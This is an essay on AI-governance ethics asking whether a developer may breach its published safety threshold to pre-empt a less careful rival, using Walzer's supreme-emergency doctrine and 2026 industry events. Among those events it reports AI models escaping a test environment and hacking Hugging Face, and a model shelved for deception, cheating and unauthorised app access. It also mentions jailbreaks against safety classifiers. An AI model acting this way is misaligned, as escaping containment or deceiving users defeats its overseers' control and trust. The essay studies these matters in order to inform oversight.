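# Supreme emergency and moral residue: may an AI developer break its own safety threshold to forestall a less careful rival?

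## A published safety threshold and a less careful rival

Several companies that build advanced AI systems have published safety thresholds. A safety threshold is a line, usually a dangerous capability, past which a developer says it will not train or release a model until it has put named safeguards in place. A developer sets out its thresholds, safeguards and procedures in a document called a safety framework. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the "Responsible Scaling Policy", and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the "Preparedness Framework". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with such a document.

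A developer makes these promises alone, but it has competitors. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a developer that keeps its promise may fall behind without preventing the danger. Whether it may then knowingly break its own threshold is partly a question about the AI industry, but also an old question in moral philosophy: can a serious enough reason justify breaking a rule that is still binding, and if so, how much of the wrong remains?

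### How a threshold works

Most thresholds are what Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, calls if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. His worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction.

The developer first defines the capability. Karnofsky sets the line at a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a similar line at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

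It is hard to test whether a model has crossed the threshold. A decisive experiment would give determined amateurs a model and some basic equipment, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that has no model, but nobody can run it. Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Volunteers can attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. A human expert can play the part of the model over a chat channel, which shows where advice helps most and supplies material for automated tests. The cheapest substitute, and the usual one when he wrote, is to ask the model chemistry and biology questions. These are easier than the real task, so a poor score is evidence that the model is far from the threshold, but a good score does not prove that it has crossed it. Testers can also miss an ability the model has if they prompt it badly. Some developers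 therefore leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that the capability is near.

The safeguards in Karnofsky's example must reliably keep even a determined user from getting weapons advice from the model. The developer must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get hold of them. The first condition is difficult to meet because users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic's protections include classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and these need testing too. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, between April 20 and September 11, 2026, the company ran bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers, rewarding outsiders for finding ways past them.

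If the safeguards are not ready, the developer waits. Karnofsky thinks it should not even store a model with the capability, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. A framework can also set different risk thresholds for stopping release and stopping training. OpenAI's early framework, as he described it in 2024, ruled out release for a model whose risk stayed "high" after safeguards, and further development at "critical".

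Many real commitments are looser than this. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause, and often didn't make clear who would decide. A promise that vague is hard to breach, so the moral question is easiest to see with a firm one.

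### Lab A and Rival B

Suppose a developer, Lab A, has promised not to release any model that gives serious help with biological weapons until a named safeguard passes outside tests. Its newest model gives such help, and the safeguard will need five more months to pass. Lab A expects a competitor, Rival B, to release a comparable model in six weeks without that safeguard. The promise includes no terms about what rivals do, and Lab A is considering releasing its own model now.

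Lab A's managers hope to forestall Rival B. An early release might win Lab A the customers and influence to press for better safeguards across the industry, or it might remove Rival B's reason to hurry. The case leaves open whether either would happen. If Lab A waits, Rival B will have the market to itself for about three and a half months. If Lab A releases now and Rival B keeps to its schedule anyway, would-be attackers will get help from an AI model six weeks sooner than if Lab A had waited.

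Lab A could lose its whole lead if it waits five months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Four different acts

If Lab A releases the model now, it knowingly breaches a threshold that is still in force. The same model could reach the market in other ways, and people often conflate these routes in public debate.

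Lab A's board could first revise the framework and publish the new text, so that the release would break no threshold. Companies often revise their frameworks. Anthropic's changelog lists eight updates between the first version of its policy in September 2023 and July 2026. Its rules require the board to approve each change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and require the company to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. A revision can still deserve criticism. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and they point out that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening unless companies publish their changes and reasons. A company that rewrites its promise the night before a release, to permit that release, may face much the same complaints as one that breaks its promise, though it has at least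 told the public that the old promise no longer holds.

A developer might instead invoke an exception clause already in its framework, which allows it to loosen the requirements under stated conditions, such as a rival going ahead without them. A developer that uses the clause under those conditions is still following its framework. Lab A's framework has no such clause. Even if it did, the condition might not yet be met, because Rival B has released nothing.

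Finally, a company can cross its threshold by mistake. Lab A's testers might fail to find the capability, or its staff might misread the results, and the lab might then release the model believing it was below the threshold. Nobody would have decided to break the promise, so there would be no decision to justify, but the lab might still have much to repair. Anthropic's policy makes some provision for such failures by letting staff report possible noncompliance anonymously and requiring the company's periodic risk reports to describe noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards, including temporary ones.

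The knowing breach is the hard case because the company accepts that its promise is binding and breaks it anyway. The distinction can also matter in law, since California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Lab A's managers are likely to defend an early release by pointing to what Rival B will do anyway. That defence depends on which of two measures of risk is used. Absolute risk is the total chance of harm from a developer's model, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the risk that the model adds to the risk from other developers' models. If R(B) is the chance of a catastrophic attack with only Rival B's model available, and R(A,B) is the chance with both available, then Lab A's marginal risk is R(A,B) − R(B).

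Lab A's absolute risk can be much larger than its marginal risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that either model alone would add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, but that both together would add only 2.2 points because mostly the same people would misuse either one. Lab A's absolute risk is then two points, while its marginal risk once Rival B's model is out is 0.2 points.

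Lab A's marginal risk is 0.2 points only once Rival B has released a comparable model. Until then it is the full two points, so the lower figure does not apply on the day Lab A proposes to act. Rival B can also take Lab A's model as given and calculate its own marginal risk as 0.2. Each company then calls its contribution minor while the public bears 2.2 points of added risk. Stelling and colleagues give a related warning that standards could fall across the whole industry because several companies measure risk relative to competitors.

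Anthropic has moved from measuring absolute risk towards measuring marginal risk. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July version, it explains that the old commitment addressed absolute risk regardless of what other developers did, whereas society is concerned with the combined risk from all developers. The company still promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

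### Real cases up to December 2026

Anthropic's reason for the rewrite is close to Lab A's reason for releasing. If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic responded by revising its policy, separating the plans it expects to carry out whatever others do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The plans still include safeguards against the kind of help at issue in Lab A's case. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice, but warns that other developers might treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

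The July 2026 policy states that the situation Anthropic feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others rush ahead, "has not yet arisen".

Developers have since reached several thresholds without necessarily breaching them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, announced that Astra was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused the model about a month earlier for triggering safety protocols and was now releasing it "anyway". Releasing a model past a capability threshold breaks an if-then commitment only if the required safeguards are missing. OpenAI said this release came with stronger safeguards, so the word "anyway", which suggests a broken promise, may be misleading.

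Anthropic reported a crossing of its own in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing in which the company said it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The company based this judgment on what it expected from future models. Under its current policy, meeting that threshold leads to plans for tighter security and monitoring and, in some circumstances, outside review. Crossing it does not by itself oblige the company to stop, but the company promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past this threshold, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor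 that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The closest parallel to Lab A's position came on November 30, 2026, when Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The six-week delay in that headline is a separate decision to postpone the first stage of training for the company's next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described the launch pause as a voluntary practice and reported that no security incident had prompted the training delay.

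So Anthropic, a leading developer, did hold back models because a safeguard was not ready, despite commercial pressure. Its situation resembles Lab A's only in that respect. Anthropic waited, whereas Lab A is considering going ahead, and neither CyberScoop nor Lotz names a rival that released a comparable model without such a safeguard in the meantime. Amodei's view of racing is mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he denies that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", but he also opposes a halt to AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. None of these events rules out a deliberate or accidental breach that a company has kept secret.

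### Three answers

One view is that Lab A must keep the threshold, because it made the promise with this kind of pressure in mind and Rival B's carelessness does not release it from the promise. Another view permits the breach only in a supreme emergency, the political philosopher Michael Walzer's term for a danger so grave and imminent that one may override an otherwise binding rule. A third view is that the commitment has lapsed, because Lab A made it on the understanding that other developers would accept similar limits, and they have not.

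## The view that the threshold must be kept

On the first view, Lab A must wait the five months until its safeguard passes, even if Rival B releases a model in the meantime. Its defenders can agree that Rival B is dangerous, but they deny that Rival B's conduct changes what Lab A owes to the people who relied on its promise or to the strangers an early release would endanger.

### The promise and those who relied on it

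Companies have presented their thresholds as promises. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) called the framework a "public commitment". It promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the required safety procedures. It expected its most immediate commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints".

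The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) why such assurances bind. If A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants to be sure of it and intending to give that assurance, and both of them understand all this, then A must do it unless B releases A or A has a special justification. Breaking the assurance can wrong B even if B loses nothing. Scanlon treats losses under a separate principle, which requires people who have led others to rely on them to take reasonable steps to prevent the resulting harm. A timely warning may be enough to satisfy that principle, but a promise requires the promised act itself, so Lab A could not keep its promise by giving its staff a week's notice.

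On this account, an early release would wrong the people who sought and received Lab A's assurance. Some employees may have joined because of the threshold, some customers may have turned down a cheaper supplier, and legislators may have put off stricter rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes similar reliance on Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Many people who feared an AI catastrophe, he writes, took the company's policy as a compromise. They would accept continued development for now, because the company would have to pause if it could not meet its own conditions. If that is right, Anthropic benefited from their acceptance before it had to do its part.

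Rival B is not a party to the promise, so nothing it does can release Lab A from it. The employees, customers and legislators could release Lab A, and Lab A could openly ask them to. But a promise made to the public has too many recipients for all of them to agree, so Lab A still needs a special justification for breaking it.

Competition looks like a poor reason for Lab A to break its promise. Lab A promised to wait because it foresaw that waiting might have drawbacks, and the most obvious one is losing ground to a rival. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a promise gives the promiser not only a reason to keep it but also a reason not to act on certain other considerations. If Lab A's promise excluded the fear of falling behind, Lab A cannot later use that fear to justify breaking it. The argument is weaker against reasons that nobody had in mind when Lab A made the promise, which might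 include a catastrophe that only Lab A could prevent.

Real frameworks are harder to treat as promises, because companies reserve the right to revise them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, complains that a policy isn't a commitment if the company can drop it at will. He was responding to Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz. Habryka grants that the policy always allowed for revision. But he says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company, and that people who expected the company to revise it often met with dismissal and insults. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, told a critic that the conditions for pausing "are very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the text stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

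Scanlon's account gives Habryka some support, because it makes a company's promises depend on what the company knowingly led people to expect. Reassurances from senior staff shape those expectations, as does the published text. The company can answer that an employee arguing on a forum does not speak for it, and that anyone who had read the revision clause knew how much assurance the company was offering.

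Habryka called Anthropic's old policy unworkable and thought it right to abandon it, so long as those who broke the promise answer for doing so. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start. Mowshowitz adds that essentially none of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep its word "purely because they said so" if the resulting pause made no sense. In the debate about AI companies, then, people have mostly used the argument from promising to demand accountability, and few have used it to rule out every departure. The argument counts more heavily against Lab A than against Anthropic, because Anthropic published its change of mind, while Lab A would break its promise without withdrawing it.

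### A rival's recklessness

Anthropic's 2023 policy also briefly makes a different argument. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how much danger they added to existing sources such as search engines. In a footnote, Anthropic allowed that a model might later move down a level, for instance if biological defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available. But it refused to count other companies' language models among these changes, because the fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

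Anthropic's stated purpose was to avoid a "race to the bottom". That practical reason might lose its force once the race was under way, but the moral case for keeping the threshold does not depend on it. A pharmacist who sells poison to a man she suspects of planning a murder is answerable for selling it, even though the shop across the street would have served him. Likewise, the victims of an attack planned with Lab A's model would have a complaint against Lab A, even if the attackers could have used Rival B's model a month later.

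The comparison is strongest when the pharmacist would gain only the money from the sale. It is less decisive if selling first would somehow close the other shop, and Lab A's managers hope for a similar effect. The footnote concerns how to measure a model's danger, not what to do in an emergency, so it does not settle their case either.

OpenAI took a different line in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote a new clause under which, if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". They also quote Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. "The race to the bottom is speeding up," he said, accusing the companies of openly racing to build uncontrollable AI while admitting the massive risks. Tegmark objected to the race as a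 whole, of which the clause is one instance. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, criticized the clause itself, which he took as a sign that nothing OpenAI says about safety is "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions.

OpenAI could reply that it announced the exception in advance, so nobody who read the framework could claim to have relied on its absence. This is a fair answer to the charge of promise-breaking, but not to Tegmark, who objects to racing whether or not a company announces it. Lab A has no such clause, so both complaints would apply to it.

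### People who never agreed

Employees and customers chose to deal with Lab A, but most of the people a biological attack would kill did not, and many have never heard of the company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar complaint to Members of the European Parliament in early 2026. PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* quotes him as comparing the attempt to build superintelligence to "playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet". He was speaking of human extinction, a larger danger than the one in Lab A's case, but the people exposed to Lab A's model would have had no more say in the risk.

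The invented figures given earlier for Lab A and Rival B illustrate the size of the imposition. Either model alone adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and the two together add 2.2. If the risk is spread evenly over the year and Rival B keeps to its schedule, six weeks with only Lab A's model on the market add 2 × 6/52, or about 0.23 points. The next three and a half months, with both models on the market, add about 0.06 points more than Rival B's model would have added alone. By releasing early, Lab A would therefore impose on everyone else an extra chance of about 1 in 350 of a catastrophic attack.

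Drivers and airlines routinely impose risks on strangers without asking, and a rule that required everyone's consent would stop nearly all activity. Defenders of the threshold therefore need more than the absence of consent. They can point out that Lab A, by publishing the threshold, declared this risk too high to impose without the safeguard. The company cannot now present the same risk as an ordinary one that everybody has to accept. Lab A might honestly conclude that it set the threshold too low, but that would be a reason to revise the framework in public.

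### The absolutist form

Some defenders would go further and say that no consequences could justify the release. The best-known modern argument of this type is in the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's pamphlet "Mr Truman's Degree". She opposed Oxford University's 1956 proposal to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as US president had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to one's ends is always murder, and that the number of lives it saves cannot make it permissible.

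Anscombe agreed that, given the conditions, the bombs had probably saved a great many lives, because the Allies would otherwise have invaded Japan. But she pointed out that the Allies had helped to create the choice between bombing and invasion by insisting on unconditional surrender and disregarding signs that Japan wanted to negotiate. Her point also applies to Lab A. Its managers see a choice between releasing now and leaving the market to a careless rival, but part of the pressure comes from Lab A's own determination to stay at the front.

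Anscombe's prohibition is harder to apply to Lab A, which does not intend anyone's death, either as an end or as a means. If people die, it will be because a third party misused the model, which Lab A had foreseen as possible and hoped to avoid. Anscombe attached great importance to the difference between intending deaths and foreseeing them, and she did not count every foreseen civilian death in war as murder. An absolutist about thresholds would have to show that breaking a grave public promise, or exposing strangers to a grave risk, is also wrong whatever the consequences. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Anscombe did include treachery among the acts that the Jewish and Christian tradition forbids absolutely. But she meant winning someone's confidence by promises of friendship and then betraying that person to enemies, which is much worse than releasing a product early. The absolutist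 argument is therefore the least well supported of the arguments for keeping the threshold.

### Developers that held back

Whatever its moral merits, the view would be of little practical use if no company could follow it and stay competitive. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a similar reason for dropping the company's pledge. PauseAI quotes him as saying that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

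OpenAI has since shown that a company can hold back a finished model while its competitors press on. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, an ability OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

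The sacrifice was smaller than it may seem. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before. So the company had new products to sell while it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It also had political reasons for caution, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Jain also spoke of a bar for the model's behaviour, which may not be one of the thresholds in OpenAI's published framework.

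Nobody at OpenAI alleged a supreme emergency, either. The company did not claim that a reckless rival was about to release something worse, or that GPT-6.1 Astra could have prevented it. The decision is good evidence that a developer can resist ordinary commercial pressure, but it does not show what a developer should or would do if waiting seemed likely to lead to deaths.

OpenAI's pause of the original Astra model, mentioned earlier, comes closer to a threshold case. On August 7, 2026, the company decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pause development at that point, and calls this the first time the company had paused any part of its development over safety. In July, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company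 Hugging Face, which added to the urgency. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and reported that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

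The halt was partial. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI launched the model in September. Lab A would have to hold out for five months.

### When waiting may allow something worse

The hardest objection applies even if everything said so far about promises and consent is right. Suppose Lab A waits, Rival B releases its model, and an attacker uses it to start an epidemic that kills thousands of people. Suppose too that an early release by Lab A would have prevented this. Lab A has then protected its own integrity, but the people who died would much rather it had broken its promise. Some of them may be people to whom Lab A made that promise.

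Defenders reply that a company is more responsible for what it does than for what it allows. The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated the distinction with two rescues. In one, rescuers hurrying to save five people drive past a sixth who also needs help. In the other, the sixth is trapped on the road, and the rescuers can reach the five only by running him over. Most people accept the first rescue and reject the second, although in both five people live and one dies. If Lab A releases its model and an attacker uses it, Lab A has contributed to the deaths. If it waits and the attacker uses Rival B's model, Lab A has at most failed to prevent them.

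Lab A's choice is less clear-cut than the one in Foot's example. Either way, an attacker would directly cause the harm, and Lab A would be raising a risk, whereas the rescuers on the road would be killing someone for certain. The distinction between doing and allowing harm also leaves people with duties to prevent harm, and few would admire Lab A's restraint if it could avert a massacre and did nothing.

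So the defence also depends on what Lab A does while it waits. It can tell the government what its tests found and what it knows of Rival B's plans. It can also warn the public and ask Rival B to hold off, perhaps offering to share its unfinished safeguard. None of this breaks the threshold, and events in 2026 suggest that it might work. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) reported that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with separate approval for each customer. In August OpenAI told the administration that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A government this interested in OpenAI's releases might well listen to Lab A's warning about Rival B.

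Company leaders have also begun to ask for help of this kind. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined a call in September for slower development. Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause with rival labs, but Siddiqui (2026) cautions in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be hard to reach. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action among the labs with government measures that would change the labs' incentives and make them easier to monitor. When OpenAI published it, the detailed proposals on pacing were still to come.

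Lab A can hardly claim that it had to break its promise if it never tried these alternatives, even though they may fail. Six weeks is a short time to persuade a government to act, the administration's approach to OpenAI was only a request, and Rival B may be in a country where Lab A's warnings have no influence.

If the developer has tried every alternative and has strong evidence that only an early release would prevent the attack, defenders of the threshold disagree about what it should do. An absolutist still opposes the release. Someone who relies on Scanlon's account cannot be so firm, because Scanlon's principle allows exceptions when there is a special justification, and preventing mass death could plausibly be one.

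## The view that a supreme emergency can justify the breach

Scanlon's principle does not specify how grave a danger must be to justify breaking a promise. Walzer gave the best-known answer to a similar question about war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that a government may break the rule against deliberately attacking civilians only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill. He returned to the idea in *Emergency Ethics* (1988), a lecture at the U.S. Air Force Academy. Someone who applied his doctrine to AI would hold Lab A to its threshold under ordinary competitive pressure and excuse a breach only in the face of a catastrophe.

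### The two conditions

Walzer holds that civilians keep their right not to be attacked even when killing them would shorten a war or save more lives than it took. He thinks this right can be overridden only if the danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind".

If the nearness of a danger were enough to justify breaking the rules, any losing side could do as it liked. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that a man with his back to the wall would use any weapon he had, whatever he had promised about it. Walzer replies that every army facing defeat has its back to the wall, and that the justification depends on what defeat would bring. Defeat might mean a lost province, a heavy indemnity, or the murder of millions. A company about to lose its market faces something much closer to the loss of a province than to mass murder.

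A serious threat is not enough either, because a government may still have other ways to defend itself. Early in the Second World War Churchill, then head of the navy, wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's iron ore. He called Britain's position a supreme emergency. Walzer agrees that Nazism was horrifying enough, but the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and the British hoped for a quick victory. He therefore describes the plan as overriding a rule "at the first minute rather than the last". The British laid the mines on April 8, 1940. Germany, which had watched months of British planning, invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore supply for the rest of the war. Lab A runs a similar risk by acting six weeks before Rival B, which might respond by hurrying.

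Walzer also rejects the idea that the better a side's cause, the more rules it may break. If civilians' rights gave way whenever violating them would save more lives, they would protect nobody in a major war. But he does not think leaders should respect those rights whatever the consequences. He writes that leaders may sacrifice themselves for the moral law, but not their countrymen. In *Emergency Ethics* he describes the danger in a supreme emergency as a threat to a community's survival and its deepest values, including a way of life that links its members to their ancestors and descendants.

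Philosophers call this structure threshold deontology. A rule holds until the consequences of following it become extreme, and beyond that point the consequences determine what is right. Walzer adds that the victims keep their rights even then, so the leaders who override those rights incur guilt.

### Britain and the bombing of German cities

Walzer's main example is the British decision to bomb German cities. In June 1940 a directive still required bomber crews to identify and aim at particular targets. In November, after a German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command received new orders to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 the aiming points were built-up areas rather than dockyards or factories. That March Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, recommended destroying working-class housing and thought this could leave a third of Germany's population homeless by 1943.

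Walzer argues that the bombing was defensible for about two years, from the defeat of France in the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. Germany was winning everywhere, and Britain had no other way to strike at it. He describes the decision as wagering a definite crime against an "immeasurable evil". Britain's leaders could not be sure that the bombing was necessary, or even calculate its chances. They could only study the case, take the best advice available and look for alternatives.

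By July 1942 Churchill was saying that Russian resistance and America's entry into the war had opened other ways to win. The bombing went on, but its defenders now argued that it would end the war sooner and with fewer deaths. Walzer does not think a faster victory can justify killing civilians. The war was virtually won when the air force destroyed Dresden in February 1945. By Walzer's figures, the bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and the great majority of those civilians died after the emergency had passed.

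Walzer's objection to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima is close to Anscombe's. American officials argued that the bombs killed fewer people than further fire-bombing would have, but the fire-bombing was their own policy, and they could have stopped it. A supreme emergency has to come from someone else's threat, as it did for Britain in 1940.

Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004), argues that Britain had more choices than Walzer supposes. It had considerable help from Australia, Canada and India, and it was partly responsible for its own dependence on bombing cities. British air force leaders had favoured attacks on population centres since 1918. In the early 1930s one officer, John Slessor, proposed using aircraft to attack supply lines and support troops instead. The Americans later attacked German supply lines with great effect before the Normandy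 landings. If Slessor's ideas had prevailed, Bellamy argues, ministers would have had other options in 1940.

A defender of Walzer can reply that ministers had to fight with the air force they had. Past mistakes may make leaders responsible for an emergency without making it less real. Similarly, if Lab A's safeguard is five months late because managers moved engineers to other products, the managers are to blame for the delay, but Rival B is no less dangerous.

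### Whether the bombing could work

A grave and imminent danger does not by itself justify an attack on civilians. Primoratz (2011) points out in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that the attack must also be able to avert the danger and be the only way to do so. In August 1941 the British government received evidence on whether its bombing met that condition.

David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, had compared 633 photographs with the crews' claims. Of the aircraft that had supposedly attacked their targets in June and July, only one in three had come within five miles. Over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, the figure was one in ten, and on moonless nights it was one in fifteen. About a third of the bombers sent out had not attacked at all, so only about two in nine of the whole force got within five miles. Even that standard is generous, because a circle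 with a five-mile radius covers nearly 80 square miles, and many of the bombs that fell inside it could have landed in fields.

The Butt Report came as a shock, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, because crews had been describing their missions as successful. More fundamentally, according to the same article, nobody quite knew what damaging German morale meant or how it would help win the war. Germany's bombing of Britain seemed, if anything, to have strengthened morale there.

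These figures help explain why Britain bombed cities, since crews that missed by miles could not reasonably aim at anything smaller, but they also cast doubt on whether bombing cities could stop Hitler. Better equipment only partly solved the problem. According to an official history published by the Government of Canada, 69 aircraft in an April 1942 raid on Cologne had orders to rely on a new radio navigation aid, and some of their bombs fell as far as ten miles away. Bellamy adds that German production in July 1944 was more than three times its level in February 1942. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because production might have grown even faster without the bombing.

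Walzer's defence is therefore more convincing for 1940 than for 1941. At first the government had little evidence except its crews' reports, and a desperate country may have to gamble on poor information. After August 1941 it had good reason to think the gamble was failing, yet the emergency, as Walzer dates it, lasted almost another year. Lab A's managers should be similarly wary of their forecasts of what an early release would achieve.

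### How high to set the bar

Primoratz notes that Walzer describes the danger in a supreme emergency in several ways, from a threat to morality itself to a threat to a state's independence. He cannot make sense of a threat to morality itself, because people went on thinking and acting morally even in Nazi and Soviet camps. He considers a state's loss of independence too small a harm to justify mass killing. He proposes replacing the supreme emergency with a "moral disaster", which covers only the extermination of an entire people or its violent expulsion from its land. He excludes even enslavement, because enslaved people can still hope for freedom.

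Primoratz also rejects Walzer's talk of a wager. He holds that people may deliberately kill innocent civilians only if they have very strong reasons to believe that it will work and that nothing else will. A defender of Walzer could object that people facing extermination seldom have evidence that good, so the requirement might forbid their only chance of survival. Primoratz accepts a rule that is "just shy of absolutism". His standard suits Lab A better than Walzer's does, because the company has several weeks to gather evidence and consult outsiders.

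Critics of both philosophers often complain that any cut-off is arbitrary. If consequences can justify killing civilians to save a nation, it is hard to see why they could not justify it to save half a nation or a large town. One can reply that a boundary may be vague without being arbitrary. Nobody can name the minute at which night begins, but midnight is clearly night. Critics also call it incoherent to ignore consequences up to a point and then let them decide. Primoratz answers that someone who rejects utilitarianism denies only that consequences are all that matters. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, likewise defends Walzer's doctrine as narrow and consistent with his belief in the value of political community.

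These replies show that the doctrine can be coherent, but they do not settle the cases in between, which people under threat judge poorly. The philosopher Stephen Nathanson suggests that many Americans would have called the period after the attacks of September 11, 2001 a supreme emergency, although it fell far short of Walzer's standard. He concludes that the ban on attacking civilians should be absolute. Primoratz replies that people can misapply any rule. He also thinks that slippery-slope warnings are weaker when keeping the rule would do more harm. Few would tell a people facing extermination to accept its fate because others might later abuse the exception.

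### Who may invoke it

Walzer had states in mind. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady asks why a state should have this exemption when a rebel movement does not, and why it should not then extend to "huge corporations" that support many people's lives and livelihoods. He argues that the exemption seems acceptable only because it is rare, and that since there is no good reason to reserve it for states, nobody should have it. Primoratz would extend it to stateless peoples but thinks corporations are in a different position. He justifies exceptions by the value of a people's continued existence, and a company's survival has no comparable value. Lab A would have to argue that it was acting to protect the public, which raises the separate question of whether it has the authority to do so.

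The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asks in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* whether the doctrine applies neutrally, so that a country's enemies could use it too. Bellamy gives the example of Serbs in Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s, who could have claimed that defeat would lead to massacre and expulsion, and that this entitled them to override the rights of others. He does not find the claim very plausible, but he thinks Walzer's doctrine leaves room for it.

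One way to exclude such claims is to reserve the exemption for victims of aggression, a condition that Stephen Coleman attributes to Walzer in *Even Dirtier Hands in War* (2015). That condition does not help with AI companies, because neither Lab A nor Rival B is an aggressor. Rival B may sincerely believe that Lab A is the careless one and break its own threshold to get ahead. If each company acts on its view of the other, both will release early and expose the public to the danger that each hoped to prevent. Lab A therefore needs evidence that would convince someone outside the company.

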